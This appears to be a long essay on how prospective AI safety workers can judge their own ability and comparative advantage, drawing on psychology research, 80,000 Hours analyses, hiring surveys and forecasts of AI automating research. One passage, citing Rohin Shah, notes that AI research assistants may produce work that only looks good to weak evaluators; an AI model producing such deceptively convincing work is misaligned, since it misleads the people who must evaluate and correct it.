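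He had some evidence for this modest view. His score on the SAT, an American college entrance test, was at the 99th percentile, which is high but not rare among researchers. He spent three months struggling to learn a difficult factoring algorithm, then met another intern who had mastered it in the same time and was presenting an improvement on the best existing method.

His record turned out much better than he had expected. In 1998 he published b-money, one of the first descriptions of a digital currency based on a shared public ledger, years before Bitcoin. He proposed updateless decision theory, an account of rational choice that AI alignment researchers later took up. He says that in 2004 he became the first person to argue for pausing AI development because making it safe is so hard. Others ignored several of these ideas for so long that he had given up on getting much recognition.

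Dai first wondered whether he had exceptional intuitions about which problems mattered, or had just been lucky. He now thinks most of his advantage may come from combining high but not world-class intelligence with scepticism about his own ideas and independence. He learned the scepticism in cryptography, where other people find subtle but undeniable flaws in one's ideas. Income from a software product let him stop paid work in his late twenties, so no employer or academic department influenced what he thought about.

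So Dai may have ranked his raw ability fairly accurately and still misjudged his contribution. He assumed that ability was what counted and that more capable people would join the field. Decades later, technical AI safety is still a small field, and Dai says hardly anyone worked on the philosophical problems he considers most important. He could have learned both things by looking at the field.

The case has limits. Dai is explaining his own success and can't rule out luck. Nick Szabo invented a similar currency at nearly the same time, so the idea may have needed a rare combination of interests more than a unique mind. It is also unclear whether Dai would have achieved more by entering AI safety at once, because he learned the self-scepticism he values in the career he chose out of self-doubt. He also agreed with a commenter that his way of working is terrible for gaining influence.

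Another commenter had applied for AI safety jobs without success and wondered whether funding would do more good if it went to somebody more talented. Dai believed something similar as a student and was wrong, but that doesn't show that the commenter is wrong too. Dai recommends being sceptical about ideas, and he looked for flaws in each proposal before arguing for it. His doubt about himself kept him out of the field, but it wasn't evidence about any particular idea.

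### Deferring less on the hard problems

tsvibt takes a similar approach in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*. AGI is AI with roughly the general abilities of a person, and tsvibt spent about a decade on how to design it to do what people want. He tells newcomers to assume that they already defer to others on many important questions without noticing. He advises them to learn what earlier researchers found but to defer as little as possible, especially on the background assumptions that determine what they study.

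He warns against a lazy version of this, in which people ask the easiest sceptical question they can think of, such as what "alignment" even means, and so avoid hearing what others have learned. In his main exercise, a game of building and breaking, the researcher proposes a complete design for a safe and useful AI, then looks for the fundamental reason it can't work. He recommends doing this five or ten times as often as one otherwise would.

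tsvibt does not promise that the reader will succeed. "You may not be cut out for this research. That's ok," he writes. The most important problems are often illegible, so people who work on them get less funding and mentorship. He would rather someone openly declined to pay that price than took a loosely related job and persuaded themselves that it addressed the hard part. He admits that his advice comes without evidence, and that he doesn't know how well his own mentoring worked.

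Judging the work also takes skill. Conceptual work offers few firm checks on whether a design is broken, and a weak researcher may miss a flaw for the same reason she introduced it. Such judgments are least reliable on the problems where tsvibt most wants people to trust themselves. Showing the design to able critics helps, and a researcher can do that without adopting their opinion of it.

### Whether people who are wrong can reason the same way

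The success stories are a biased sample. Yudkowsky calls the Japanese example and the light bulbs cherry-picked, and admits that he endorsed a theory of obesity that turned out to be badly wrong. He also wrote down both the 10% and the 0.1% after the event. Had they been competing forecasts made beforehand, a success would have favoured the first by a hundred to one. If 1,000 writers each privately gave themselves a 10% chance and two succeeded, those two could tell the same story, even though the group had overestimated its chances fiftyfold.

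Yudkowsky argues that reminders such as "being wrong feels just like being right" are useless because they apply equally to people who are right. But his own reason for confidence, that he knows the book he is trying to write and can't yet show it to Pat, has the same defect because, as Pat observes, people with worthless physics theories say this too. The stranger responds by quoting a letter in which John Maynard Keynes correctly predicted that his next book would transform economics, but a crank could quote the same letter.

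When Pat doubts his calibration, the younger Yudkowsky replies that he has tested it. He answered ten questions with ranges that he was 90% sure contained the answer, and exactly one range missed. A perfectly calibrated person gets that result about 39% of the time, but someone whose ranges contain the answer only 80% of the time gets it about 27% of the time. The test barely distinguishes the two, and it is weak evidence about how well someone forecasts their own success.

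DiPaolo's account of self-licensing explains how a good opinion of oneself can do harm even when it is deserved. People who use their credentials to excuse dubious thinking may lack those credentials, or may be wrong that the credentials excuse it. Suppose a researcher once spotted a problem that everyone else had missed, and now skips outside review on the grounds that she sees what others don't. She did spot the problem, but that doesn't make it safe for her to skip review.

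DiPaolo imagines a man who becomes famous for changing his mind about religion after an open-minded search. The man gradually stops reading his critics and dismisses anyone who disagrees. He feels secure because he is known to be open-minded, so learning that he really was open-minded has helped make him less so. DiPaolo also describes "emboldening", in which manipulators tell stories about mavericks such as Galileo to make people trust themselves over experts. Yudkowsky isn't trying to manipulate anybody, but his stories could have the same effect on a reader who is already too confident.

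In the book's conclusion, *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, he predicts that somebody will horribly misuse his advice, and expects it to help underconfident people more than overconfident ones. But readers then have to judge themselves to know which kind they are. Suspicion of one's motives doesn't settle the matter either. *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk* is by someone who gave up on AI safety work after noticing "self-aggrandizing motivated reasoning", and then thought there was a good argument that such work has less than a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of being effective, a level of confidence that almost no evidence could justify in either direction.

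DiPaolo's analysis also contains a good reply on Yudkowsky's behalf. Licensing errors arise when people reflect on who they are and what they have achieved. Someone who helps a woman who has fallen from her wheelchair is usually thinking about her, not about their own credentials. Similarly, a researcher who asks only whether an argument holds isn't thinking about any credential she could misuse. She goes wrong if she starts to take pride in judging the work itself and stops doing it.

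Aaronson gives a different reply to a commenter who complained that Yudkowsky suspects everyone's incentives except his own. Aaronson says that many people see themselves as the only unbiased ones, and that those interesting enough to read are usually right in at least a few cases. That can make them worth listening to, especially if the topic predicts when they will be right. This helps a reader or a funder more than the people themselves, who believe they are right in every case.

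People can also combine the two views. The blog Bayesian Investor, in a review also called *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), faults Yudkowsky for treating them as rivals. It cites the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who advises people to balance the details of a case against how similar cases turned out. How much weight each view should get depends partly on how much time and money a trial takes. Yudkowsky could test his light bulbs in one winter for $600, and a researcher can try to find a flaw in a published argument in a weekend, so neither needs to know their rank first. But someone who would have to give up three years' salary before learning anything needs to estimate their chances first, and should start from the base rate.

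## The view that comparative advantage matters more than rank

Someone unlikely to become one of the best alignment researchers may still be very useful to the field in another role, and someone who would make an excellent researcher may do more good by leaving the research to others. Rank in one kind of work isn't enough to decide what a person should do, because it doesn't account for what else they could do or who else is available.

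### Ricardo's argument applied to careers

The economist David Ricardo set out the principle in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). In his example, England needs 100 workers for a year to make a certain amount of cloth, and 120 to make a certain amount of wine. Portugal needs only 90 for the cloth and 80 for the wine, so it is better at both. If each country makes its own cloth and wine, England uses 220 workers and Portugal 170. If England makes the cloth for both countries and Portugal makes the wine, they use 200 and 160. Both countries save labour, even though Portugal stops making cloth, which it makes better than England does.

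Todd was the main author of 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* (2018), which applies the principle to two imaginary people, Carlie and Dave. Each can do research or outreach, and would have this much impact in arbitrary units:

| Person | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If either role has room for both Carlie and Dave, both should do outreach, for a total of 11. If a second person in a role adds nothing, the total is 8 with Carlie in outreach and Dave in research, and 6 with the roles reversed. In that case Dave should do research, although he is worse at it than Carlie and worse at it than at outreach. He gives up only 3 units by moving from outreach to research, while Carlie would give up 5.

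You could not reach this answer by looking at Dave alone. His single-player advantage is in outreach, and so is his personal fit, since he is 57% as productive as Carlie there and only 50% as productive in research. People also mistake comparative advantage for whatever they rank highest at. The world's best maintainer of an obsolete accounting program might do more good as a mediocre designer for a charity that has no other designer.

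### When the advice holds

The result depends on how the value of a role changes as more people enter it. 80,000 Hours finds the same pattern under milder diminishing returns, where the value of each kind of work grows with the square root of effort. The pattern disappears if value grows with the square of effort, so that people achieve more by joining forces. With the figures above, putting both people in outreach then gives a total value of 121, compared with at most 50 if they split up.

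Roles can also be complementary, meaning each makes the other more valuable. 80,000 Hours imagines 30 Carlies and 30 Daves who can either work directly on a problem or take a paid job and donate. Each direct worker costs $2. A Carlie can produce 3 units in direct work or donate $4, and a Dave can produce 1 unit or donate $2. The Daves should donate, even though each Carlie would give twice as much. If all the Daves donate, their $60 pays for all the Carlies, who produce 90 units. If 20 Carlies donate instead, their $80 pays for the other 40 people, who produce only 60.

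Such cases are more common when a community's skills don't match its needs. Suppose half of its jobs are in research and half in operations (the administrative work that keeps an organisation running). If half of its members are suited to each, everyone can do the work that suits them. If 70% are suited to research, some of the surplus 20% may do more good in operations.

People also have to respond to one another's choices. If Dave will do outreach whatever happens, 80,000 Hours concludes that Carlie should do research, because she would add 2 units there and nothing as a second outreach worker. This reverses the original advice for her.

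But the reversal assumes that Dave keeps the outreach job even if Carlie wants it. Usually an employer chooses between applicants, so Carlie's marginal contribution depends, like Ana's, on how replaceable she is and on what the other applicant does next. Without Carlie, Dave does outreach and the total is 4. If Carlie gets the job and Dave does nothing, she adds 3. If he moves into research instead, she adds 4. She would add only 2 by going into research, so she should apply for the outreach job. She also needn't worry much about taking the job from someone better, as long as the employer can tell who is better.

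### Finding out what other people can do

Finding one's comparative advantage takes much more knowledge of other people than finding one's rank. A person who wants to rank herself in research has to compare herself with other researchers, but to find her comparative advantage she needs to know how good everyone would be in every role. For 600 people and ten roles, that is 6,000 estimates, plus a guess about who would be willing to move. 80,000 Hours therefore recommends starting from one's single-player advantage and adjusting it only as far as evidence about other people justifies.

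The comparison is easiest between two people who know each other. When 80,000 Hours was new, Todd and his colleague Matt each considered running the organisation or earning money to fund it. They judged that Todd would run it better and Matt could earn more, so Todd became chief executive, though earning might have been his better option if he had ignored what Matt could do.

Applicants rarely know their rivals, but hiring managers do. 80,000 Hours suggests asking them how much the applicant would achieve, how much the next-best candidate would achieve, and what the other candidates would do if they didn't get the job. An applicant can also ask how large an annual donation the organisation would accept instead of their work. Suppose the manager says $150,000 for this applicant and $130,000 for the runner-up. An applicant who could earn enough elsewhere to donate more than $20,000 a year would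 help the organisation more by donating and letting the runner-up take the job. Managers may not know what the other candidates would do instead, since those candidates have little reason to tell them.

Surveys of needed skills cover more people but are less informative for each person. A skill can be in demand and still be a poor choice if many people in the community already have it. 80,000 Hours gives the example of philosophy, which is needed but has a very high bar because the effective altruism community (people who try to do the most good they can with their money and careers) attracts so many strong philosophers. Friends are a poor substitute for a survey, because someone whose friends are all excellent programmers may conclude that programming isn't their advantage, even if the skill is rare in the wider community.

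In trade, prices reveal comparative advantage. English merchants find it profitable to sell cloth to Portugal without anyone comparing labour figures. Fields that run on donations have no such prices, so people have to use job offers and rejections as a rough signal. One software engineer wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that he thought he was better at engineering than writing, but he had little luck with engineering applications and kept winning small prizes for writing. He wondered whether his comparative advantage lay outside engineering, since the community already had plenty of engineering talent. A handful of results can't settle that, but they do reflect the real competition, which he couldn't observe directly.

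### Skills that AI safety organisations lack

Employers in AI safety mostly say they lack experienced people. MATS's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* draws on 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It reports that technical organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise newcomers, so they hired only people who needed little supervision. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* similarly reports that employers want people who can lead work independently and who care about the risks, though BlueDot was also promoting its own introductory course.

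Junior researchers are not scarce. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review from spring 2026, projects that between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish research fellowships that year, more than three times the roughly 600 people in technical safety work in the 2025 count. According to the review, research managers are especially hard to find, and a great research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher. Someone who ranks in the middle as a researcher but organises people well is in a situation close to Dave's.

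The 38 organisation leaders surveyed for 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) had trouble finding people outside research, including chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who understand the issues around AI. Several said that one to three years of relevant experience plus a course or fellowship could be enough outside technical research. The spring 2026 review adds senior operations staff and grantmakers to the list. It cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety, distributing hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

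Job postings are a less personal measure of which skills are needed. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) analysed three years of AI safety and security vacancies on 80,000 Hours' job board. Research was the most common requirement, at 43%, but at the large AI companies 49% of postings required information security and 37% required research. Of 349 leadership postings, 52% required management skills and fewer than 9% required research.

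These figures measure only demand, but a shortage also depends on supply. Research is the most common requirement, but most of the training programmes teach it. Information security skills are more likely to be in short supply, because nearly half of the companies' postings list them and the spring review found very few programmes that teach them. The evidence for a shortage of founders is weaker still, and the review found no solid data showing one.

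A reported shortage also doesn't mean a given applicant will get the job. According to the same review, many generalist vacancies attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. The review's author, who had been in the field for four months, warns that most of the published information comes from a few organisations, especially MATS. A graduate also can't choose to be a senior researcher, and the listed skills that a newcomer could act on soon are mostly in policy, operations and security.

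### Dividing a problem among a hundred people

Comparative advantage also affects how much of a problem one person should try to solve. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum was replying to a talk that urged people to take "heroic responsibility", or treat the whole outcome as their own job. The commenter argued that 100 people who each solve 1% of a problem will solve all of it, while 100 people who each try to solve all of it and manage 0.01% will leave 99% undone. The commenter thought that heroic responsibility leads people to undervalue management and maintenance, and to quit useful jobs because they can't see how those jobs will solve everything.

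The speaker replied that people do far more harm by taking too little responsibility, and that he had never heard of anyone who would only accept a job that solved everything. Both offered only impressions, and the commenter made up the percentages for illustration.

The arithmetic also assumes that the hundred people cover a hundred different parts. If each picks one of 100 equal parts at random, they will leave about 37 untouched on average. Where the parts are complementary, one gap can make the other work useless, as when researchers find a way to make AI safer and nobody persuades a company to use it. *Path to Victory* argues that no central authority will draw up a plan and assign tasks, and that because people differ in commitment and ability, a few may be able to take responsibility for the whole problem but most cannot. This too is a division of labour, since somebody has to look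 for the missing parts. That person needs a broad view of the field more than a high rank in any one speciality.

### AI systems as workers

Researchers can also compare themselves with AI systems that do research. Ricardo's argument seems reassuring here, since in his example England still had work even though Portugal was better at producing both goods. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can run 20 experiments or check 4 results, and a human researcher can run 1 experiment or check 1 result. In the time it takes to check a result, the AI could run 5 experiments and the human only 1, so the human should do the checking. If the AI systems are always busy, each hour she spends checking a result frees 15 minutes of AI time, enough for 5 more experiments, compared with the 1 she could have run herself.

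This depends on AI time being scarce. If the AI can check four results an hour and a researcher paid $60 an hour can check one, the break-even price of AI time is $240 an hour. At $400 an hour, each AI check costs $100, so the researcher is cheaper. At $8 an hour, each AI check costs $2, and the researcher's hourly pay would buy 30 of them. She still has a comparative advantage in checking, but a funder would get far more by spending her salary on computing. She can use comparative advantage to choose a job, but it doesn't guarantee that the job is worth a salary. AI time may stay scarce for longer outside the big AI companies, where researchers have less computing power and little access to unreleased models.

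When AI labour is cheap, human work keeps its value, and can even become more valuable, where AI can't yet do it well enough or where it needs a human for some other reason. In one of 80,000 Hours' formulas, the value produced is research multiplied by outreach. If AI makes research ten times as plentiful, each unit of outreach is worth ten times as much, until AI can do the outreach too.

Mathematicians have faced this problem earlier than most people. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis in about six weeks of work with the company's model Claude. The result implies the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis. The proof is some 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had estimated that humans and AI would jointly solve the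 problem around 2050. Software confirmed the logic before people had understood it, so in this case humans were no longer needed to check correctness either.

The same article covers a survey that three graduate students in MIT's mathematics department conducted before the proof appeared. They received 268 anonymous replies from graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 universities. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) quotes the survey's question about whether respondents had become more or less likely to continue in academic mathematics. Nearly 70% said they had become less likely. Of those who used AI in their research, more than half disliked doing so, yet more than 60% paid for it themselves. About 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive ChatGPT subscription.

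The survey began as a questionnaire for a letter about the trouble AI was causing, so worried people were probably more likely to answer. Those who said they may leave might also stay. Still, the survey shows people responding to a change in who else can do their work. If many of them turn to the mathematical side of AI safety, mathematical skill will become more common in the field, and a newcomer who has it will stand out less.

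Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) are more hopeful in *Mathematics of the Future*. They write that AI can now produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no human help, and that mathematicians shouldn't try to compete at producing theorems. They see the human role as deep understanding, judgment, vision and communication. They are mathematicians defending their profession, so they aren't neutral, and AI may improve at these things too. Their argument is strongest for understanding, because a machine can't replace the understanding that people want to have themselves.

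Safety researchers have given similar advice about their own field. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) sorted alignment work by how soon he expected AI to take it over. He expected AI to do nearly all well-specified technical work, such as running a defined experiment, within 6 to 12 months of March 2026, with more open-ended technical work to follow. He thought people would keep two kinds of work for at least 18 months: turning vague worries into precise questions, and judging which research directions matter. He called these his team's comparative advantage and advised funders to stop paying for people who mainly carry out experiments.

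One of his guesses has lost much of its practical value. He thought that well-defined mathematics might lag behind experimental machine learning by 6 to 12 months, which would keep human theorists essential for longer. The Riemann proof came eight months later. He had less evidence for his claims about judgment because he knew of no good tests of it. He mentioned one person who thought that by the end of the year humans might no longer have better views than AI.

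The employers whom MATS interviewed expected a similar but slower shift. They still wanted Iterators, MATS's term for people who quickly run experiments on an existing research agenda, but expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. Most technical organisations thought that Connectors, who create new research agendas, would become more valuable within two years. Meanwhile, AI may be raising the level of skill people need. Senior engineers noticed and corrected badly designed AI code, while juniors often accepted it and had to rewrite it later.

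This makes evaluation look like a lasting human role, but only for people who are good at it. In *rohinmshah's Shortform*, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind compares using AI for alignment research to hiring people more competent than himself. He warns that an employer who is bad at evaluating work may hire someone whose work only looks good, and he thinks such risks are more severe with AI. There is also a reason to keep people in this role after AI becomes better at it. A favourable verdict on an AI system's trustworthiness adds little if it comes from a copy of the same system, though a human verdict also adds little if the person can't follow the work. Carlsmith expects conceptual research to be the hardest for people to evaluate, and in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* he argues that automating the experimental part would help a great deal with automating the rest.

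Anyone choosing what to learn therefore has to guess how long a shortage will last. In 2018, 80,000 Hours advised against training for a shortage that a wave of newcomers might soon fill, and AI systems could fill one faster than people can. Lermen (2026) quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who in May estimated a 60% chance of AI research and development with no human involvement by the end of 2028. A student who starts a four-year doctorate now would finish about two years after that date. AI is less likely to fill some shortages, because filling them takes more than ability. A government post that requires European citizenship will still require it when AI can write the policy memos, as long as the government wants a person in the post.

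## How accurate people's ratings of their own ability are

Someone choosing between research and operations has to judge how good they would be at each, usually starting with their own estimate. Thousands of studies have compared people's ratings of their own ability with test scores, grades and supervisors' ratings, and found that self-ratings predict these measures, but only weakly.

### How closely self-ratings follow performance

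*Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.29 between people's ratings of their own ability and their measured performance. Self-ratings therefore account for only about 8% of the variation in performance. The correlations ranged from 0.09 for nonverbal skills, such as telling whether somebody is lying, to 0.63 for language skills. Feedback may explain the difference, since language learners often find out whether they were right, while people rarely find out whether someone they suspected of lying actually was.

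The correlation also varied with the kind of task and the kind of question:

| What varied | Higher correlation | Lower correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | Specific skill: 0.28 | General ability: 0.18 |
| Familiarity | Familiar task: 0.32 | Unfamiliar task: 0.26 |
| Complexity | Simple task: 0.32 | Complex task: 0.20 |
| Scoring | Objective: 0.30 | Subjective: 0.22 |

When a newcomer asks whether she is good at alignment research, her self-rating falls under the less accurate condition in every row of the table. She would do better to ask something narrower, such as whether she could reproduce a particular paper in two weeks. But the differences in the table are only suggestive, because some are based on two meta-analyses each and Zell and Krizan did not test them formally. Complex work is also harder to score, so poor measurement may explain some of the low correlation between self-ratings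 and performance on complex tasks.

People rated their ability hardly more accurately after doing the task than before it. The correlation between self-rated and measured ability was 0.29 afterwards and 0.27 beforehand. A few months of research may therefore do little to correct someone's opinion of her own ability unless somebody also tells her how good the work was.

Newer work on intelligence gives almost the same figure. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2024), a meta-analysis of 93 studies with nearly 37,000 participants, found a correlation of 0.30 between self-rated and tested intelligence. An earlier version, Patzl's master's thesis *You (don't) know best what you can do* (2021), used 98 studies and found 0.31, or 0.39 after correcting for measurement error. People judged their numerical ability most accurately, perhaps because everyday tasks such as splitting a bill show them whether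 they were right.

### What a correlation of 0.3 means at the top

Suppose self-ratings and ability both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.3. The highest 1% of self-ratings average about 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected ability of the people who gave them is 0.3 × 2.67, or about 0.8, standard deviations above the mean. That is the 79th percentile. About three in ten of these people are in the top tenth for ability, and about one in five is below average.

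Only 5.6% of people with such high self-ratings are really in the top 1%. That is more than five times the 1% chance for people in general, but 17 out of 18 people who conclude from their self-rating that they are in the top 1% will be wrong. With the correlation of 0.20 for complex tasks, the typical person in this group is at the 70th percentile, and just over 3% of the group are in the top 1%. With Patzl's corrected correlation of 0.39, about 8% are.

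These figures assume the person resembles the participants in the studies, who varied widely in ability. Applicants to a selective fellowship probably vary less. If their abilities are only 60% as spread out, and their self-ratings are as noisy as other people's, the correlation falls from 0.3 to about 0.19. The figures also rely on a bell curve, an approximation that matters most at the extremes, where studies have few participants.

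The calculation also assumes that only 1% of people rate themselves in the top 1%. If 5% do, the chance that any one of them is right falls to just under 4%.

### The better-than-average effect

People tend to rate themselves too highly. *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) pooled 291 samples with more than 950,000 participants. On average, people rated themselves 0.78 standard deviations better than a typical peer. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 78% of people thought they were better than that peer. The bias was smaller for abilities than for personality traits.

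In a 1977 survey that Zell and colleagues cite, 94% of faculty members at the University of Nebraska rated themselves above-average teachers. Most teachers can be above average if a few terrible ones pull the average down. Studies that ask for a percentile avoid this problem, because only half of a group can be above the median, and they also find that people overrate themselves.

This is much stronger evidence than multifoliaterose's own memories for his claim that people flatter themselves by default, though the bias is weaker among East Asians than among European-Americans. Vanity seems to be part of the cause. In *Unskilled and Don't Want to Be Aware of It*, Kim, Chiu and Bregant (2015) gave people a visual-pun task, then varied how personally relevant it seemed before asking them how well they had done. Poor performers overrated themselves less when the task seemed less relevant to them.

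Self-ratings can still be useful when everyone shares the same bias. If every applicant overstated her test score by ten points, a funder could still rank them correctly. But an applicant deciding alone whether to leave her job would be misled, because she wouldn't know to subtract the ten points.

### Why hard tasks make people rank themselves too low

The bias reverses when a task is hard. People routinely rate themselves below the median at juggling and riding a unicycle. In one experiment that Moore and Healy (2008) cite in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, students on average estimated their chance of beating another student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon at 6%.

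Moore and Healy measured overestimation and overplacement on the same tasks. Their 82 participants took 18 ten-question quizzes, six of them easy and six hard. After each quiz, they guessed their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant, and earned more if they guessed accurately.

On the easy quizzes, participants scored 8.86 on average and guessed 8.64, so they slightly underestimated their scores. They still placed themselves 0.48 points too high relative to the person they were compared with. On the hard quizzes, they scored 0.71 and guessed 1.50, so they overestimated their scores, but they placed themselves 1.36 points too low relative to the other person.

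The proposed explanation needs neither vanity nor low self-esteem. People have imperfect information about their own performance and even less about other people's, so they rely partly on what they expected beforehand, especially when judging others. Suppose that someone expects everyone to score about 5 out of 10, then learns that she scored 1. The quiz may have been hard for everybody, or she may have done unusually badly. In Moore and Healy's model, her best guess for the others is a weighted average of the two numbers:

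guess for others = *w* × 5 + (1 − *w*) × 1

Here *w* is the share of the variation in scores that she attributes to differences between people rather than between quizzes. If *w* is one half, she guesses that the others scored 3 and concludes that she is two points behind. If they in fact also averaged 1, she has ranked herself too low, even though she reasoned sensibly.

The participants learned their own and the other person's scores after every quiz, but their errors didn't steadily shrink over the 18 rounds. They were also too sure of their guesses at every level of difficulty. The ranges they were about 90% confident in contained the true score only 73% of the time.

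A new alignment researcher is in a similar position. She knows how often she has been confused, but she mostly sees other people's finished papers, so she may mistake the difficulty of the problem for a weakness of her own.

### Forgetting that rivals chose to compete

Someone who enters a field competes with other people who also thought it worth entering. In 1999 the economists Camerer and Lovallo used a game to test whether people allow for this, and Danková and Servátka repeated it in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (2019). Each player has $10 and decides whether to enter a market where between two and eight entrants can succeed. The successful entrants share $50, and the other entrants lose their $10. Players' ranks depend on chance in some rounds and on their performance on a quiz or a set of puzzles in others.

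Camerer and Lovallo found that more people entered when rank depended on skill. Entry was highest among volunteers who knew in advance that skill would affect their pay. They presumably thought they were good at quizzes, but seem to have forgotten that the other volunteers thought the same of themselves. Economists call this mistake reference-group neglect.

The result may not hold widely. Six of the eight original sessions included only men. When Danková and Servátka ran the game with 59 men and 59 women, volunteers who knew that skill would matter entered less often than other players. The difference came from the women among them, who had good reason to enter less often because they did worse than the men on a quiz about sports and current events. In a second experiment, in which players added numbers, volunteers who knew that skill would matter entered about as often as other players.

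*Overconfidence*, a chapter on a behavioural economics blog, describes an experiment in which too few people entered a market when it appeared difficult. Work that looks easy from outside is therefore more likely to attract too many people.

Even without good evidence on how common reference-group neglect is, an applicant can guard against it by comparing herself with other likely applicants instead of her classmates.

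### Impostor feelings and gender differences

Some capable people underrate themselves for years. In 1978, the psychologists Pauline Clance and Suzanne Imes described high-achieving women who believed they had fooled everyone about their ability, and later researchers found the same impostor feelings in men. In *Prevalence, Predictors, and Treatment of Impostor Syndrome*, Bravata and colleagues (2020) reviewed 62 studies and found that estimates of how common these feelings are ranged from 9% to 82%, depending largely on the questionnaire and cut-off score.

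Feeling like a fraud is evidence of low ability only if less able people feel it more often, and the prevalence figures don't show that. Based on Moore and Healy's model, a capable person in a hard field could feel this way because she sees her own failures more clearly than other people's and concludes that she is behind her peers.

Women also tend to rate themselves lower than men do. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* cites a study in which women underestimated their IQ by more than six points. With an error of six points, a woman whose IQ is 115, which is higher than 84% of people's, would estimate it at 109, which is higher than about 73%. But the meta-analysis found no significant difference between men and women in how closely self-ratings followed test scores. So even if women's self-ratings are too low, they may be as useful for comparing women with each other as men's are for comparing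 men.

People who do equally well can describe their work differently, even when they know exactly how well they did. Exley and Kessler's *The Gender Gap in Self-Promotion* (2022) found that women described their performance to potential employers less favourably than men who had performed equally well. The gap remained when participants knew their results, and when they had nothing to gain by promoting themselves. A funder comparing applications should ask what each person did and how it scored, because "I did well" can mean different things from different applicants.

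### The Dunning-Kruger effect

The best-known claim about self-assessment is that the least skilled people overrate themselves the most. In 1999, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested students on logic, grammar and humour and asked them how they had done. On the logic test, according to *Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022), the bottom quarter of students scored at about the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 68th. The top quarter placed themselves somewhat too low.

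Kruger and Dunning explained this by arguing that people need much the same skill to recognise a wrong answer as to find the right one, so those who lack it perform badly and can't tell. If they are right, a weak researcher won't judge her own ability more accurately by thinking harder about it.

However, most of the pattern also appears in random numbers. If 1,000 imaginary people each get a random test percentile and an unrelated random self-rating, the bottom quarter by test result averages about the 12th percentile, but its self-ratings average 50, like everyone else's. It seems to overrate itself by about 38 points, and the top quarter seems to underrate itself by as much. If general optimism raises everyone's average self-rating to 65, the bottom quarter's self-ratings are about 53 points too high and the top quarter's about 23 points too low. In the real logic test, the bottom quarter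 overrated itself by 56 points.

The statistician Andrew Gelman discusses this argument in a 2021 blog post, *Can the "Dunning-Kruger effect" be explained as a misunderstanding of regression*. He quotes an account of simulations with random data that Nuhfer and colleagues published in 2016 and 2017, and of a similar simulation by Ackerman and colleagues in 2002. A commenter on the post noticed that noise can't be the whole explanation, because all four groups in the original study placed themselves above the 50th percentile. Noise would have left the average self-rating at 50, so people must also have been optimistic about their ability.

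The limits of the scale may add to the pattern, because somebody who scored zero can guess too high but not too low. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) base their account on these limits in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*. *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017) adds that people overrate themselves more on hard tasks, and that any given task is harder for the less able.

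McIntosh and colleagues tested the double burden directly in a preregistered study. To measure skill, they had 151 students and graduates solve 48 visual puzzles. The participants then solved another 90, rating their confidence after each. Measuring skill and self-rating errors on separate puzzles removes the most obvious statistical artefact. Less skilled participants still overrated themselves more, with a correlation of −0.57 between skill and the error in participants' estimates of their own rank.

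But in the statistical analysis, differences in performance drove the pattern, and differences in insight, if they mattered at all, slightly weakened it. Poor performers were less confident than good ones when they rated individual puzzles. They had less information about which answers were right, but they used it just as efficiently.

The basic observation that people who do badly on such tests overrate themselves on average has held up, and Gelman notes that it is worth knowing even if the reason is statistical. The idea that incompetence keeps people from recognizing their own incompetence has much weaker support, though researchers still disagree. Coutinho, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Unskilled and unaware*, report that low performers' confidence in their self-assessments rose with the size of their errors. *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness* also cites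 two of the original 1999 studies, and later work, as evidence against a purely statistical explanation. By contrast, *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* (2024) looked for the effect in creativity, which is closer to research ability than grammar is, and did not find strong support for it.

The random numbers also show why the popular version of the effect is a poor guide to very hard work. If difficulty lowers the average self-rating to 35 in every quarter, people in the bottom quarter overrate themselves by about 23 points and people in the top quarter underrate themselves by about 53, so the most able people make the largest errors.

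### People drawn to a very hard problem

Much alignment research is very hard, so these findings predict that people who try it will tend to overestimate how well they will do but underestimate how they rank against others who try it. The strongest may underrate their rank the most, and some will stay out of the field, as Wei Dai did when he was a student.

People who apply do so partly because they rate themselves highly, so they can overrate themselves even when people in general underrate themselves. Suppose that difficulty lowers self-ratings by half a standard deviation, so that the average person places herself at the 31st percentile. Someone who places herself at the 84th percentile is then 1.5 standard deviations above the average self-rating. If the correlation between self-ratings and ability is 0.3, her expected ability is 0.3 × 1.5, or 0.45 standard deviations above average, which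 is the 67th percentile.

A funder can therefore meet mostly overconfident applicants while many capable people never apply. Lewis worries about overconfidence and Yudkowsky about underconfidence, and both could be right about the people they have in mind.

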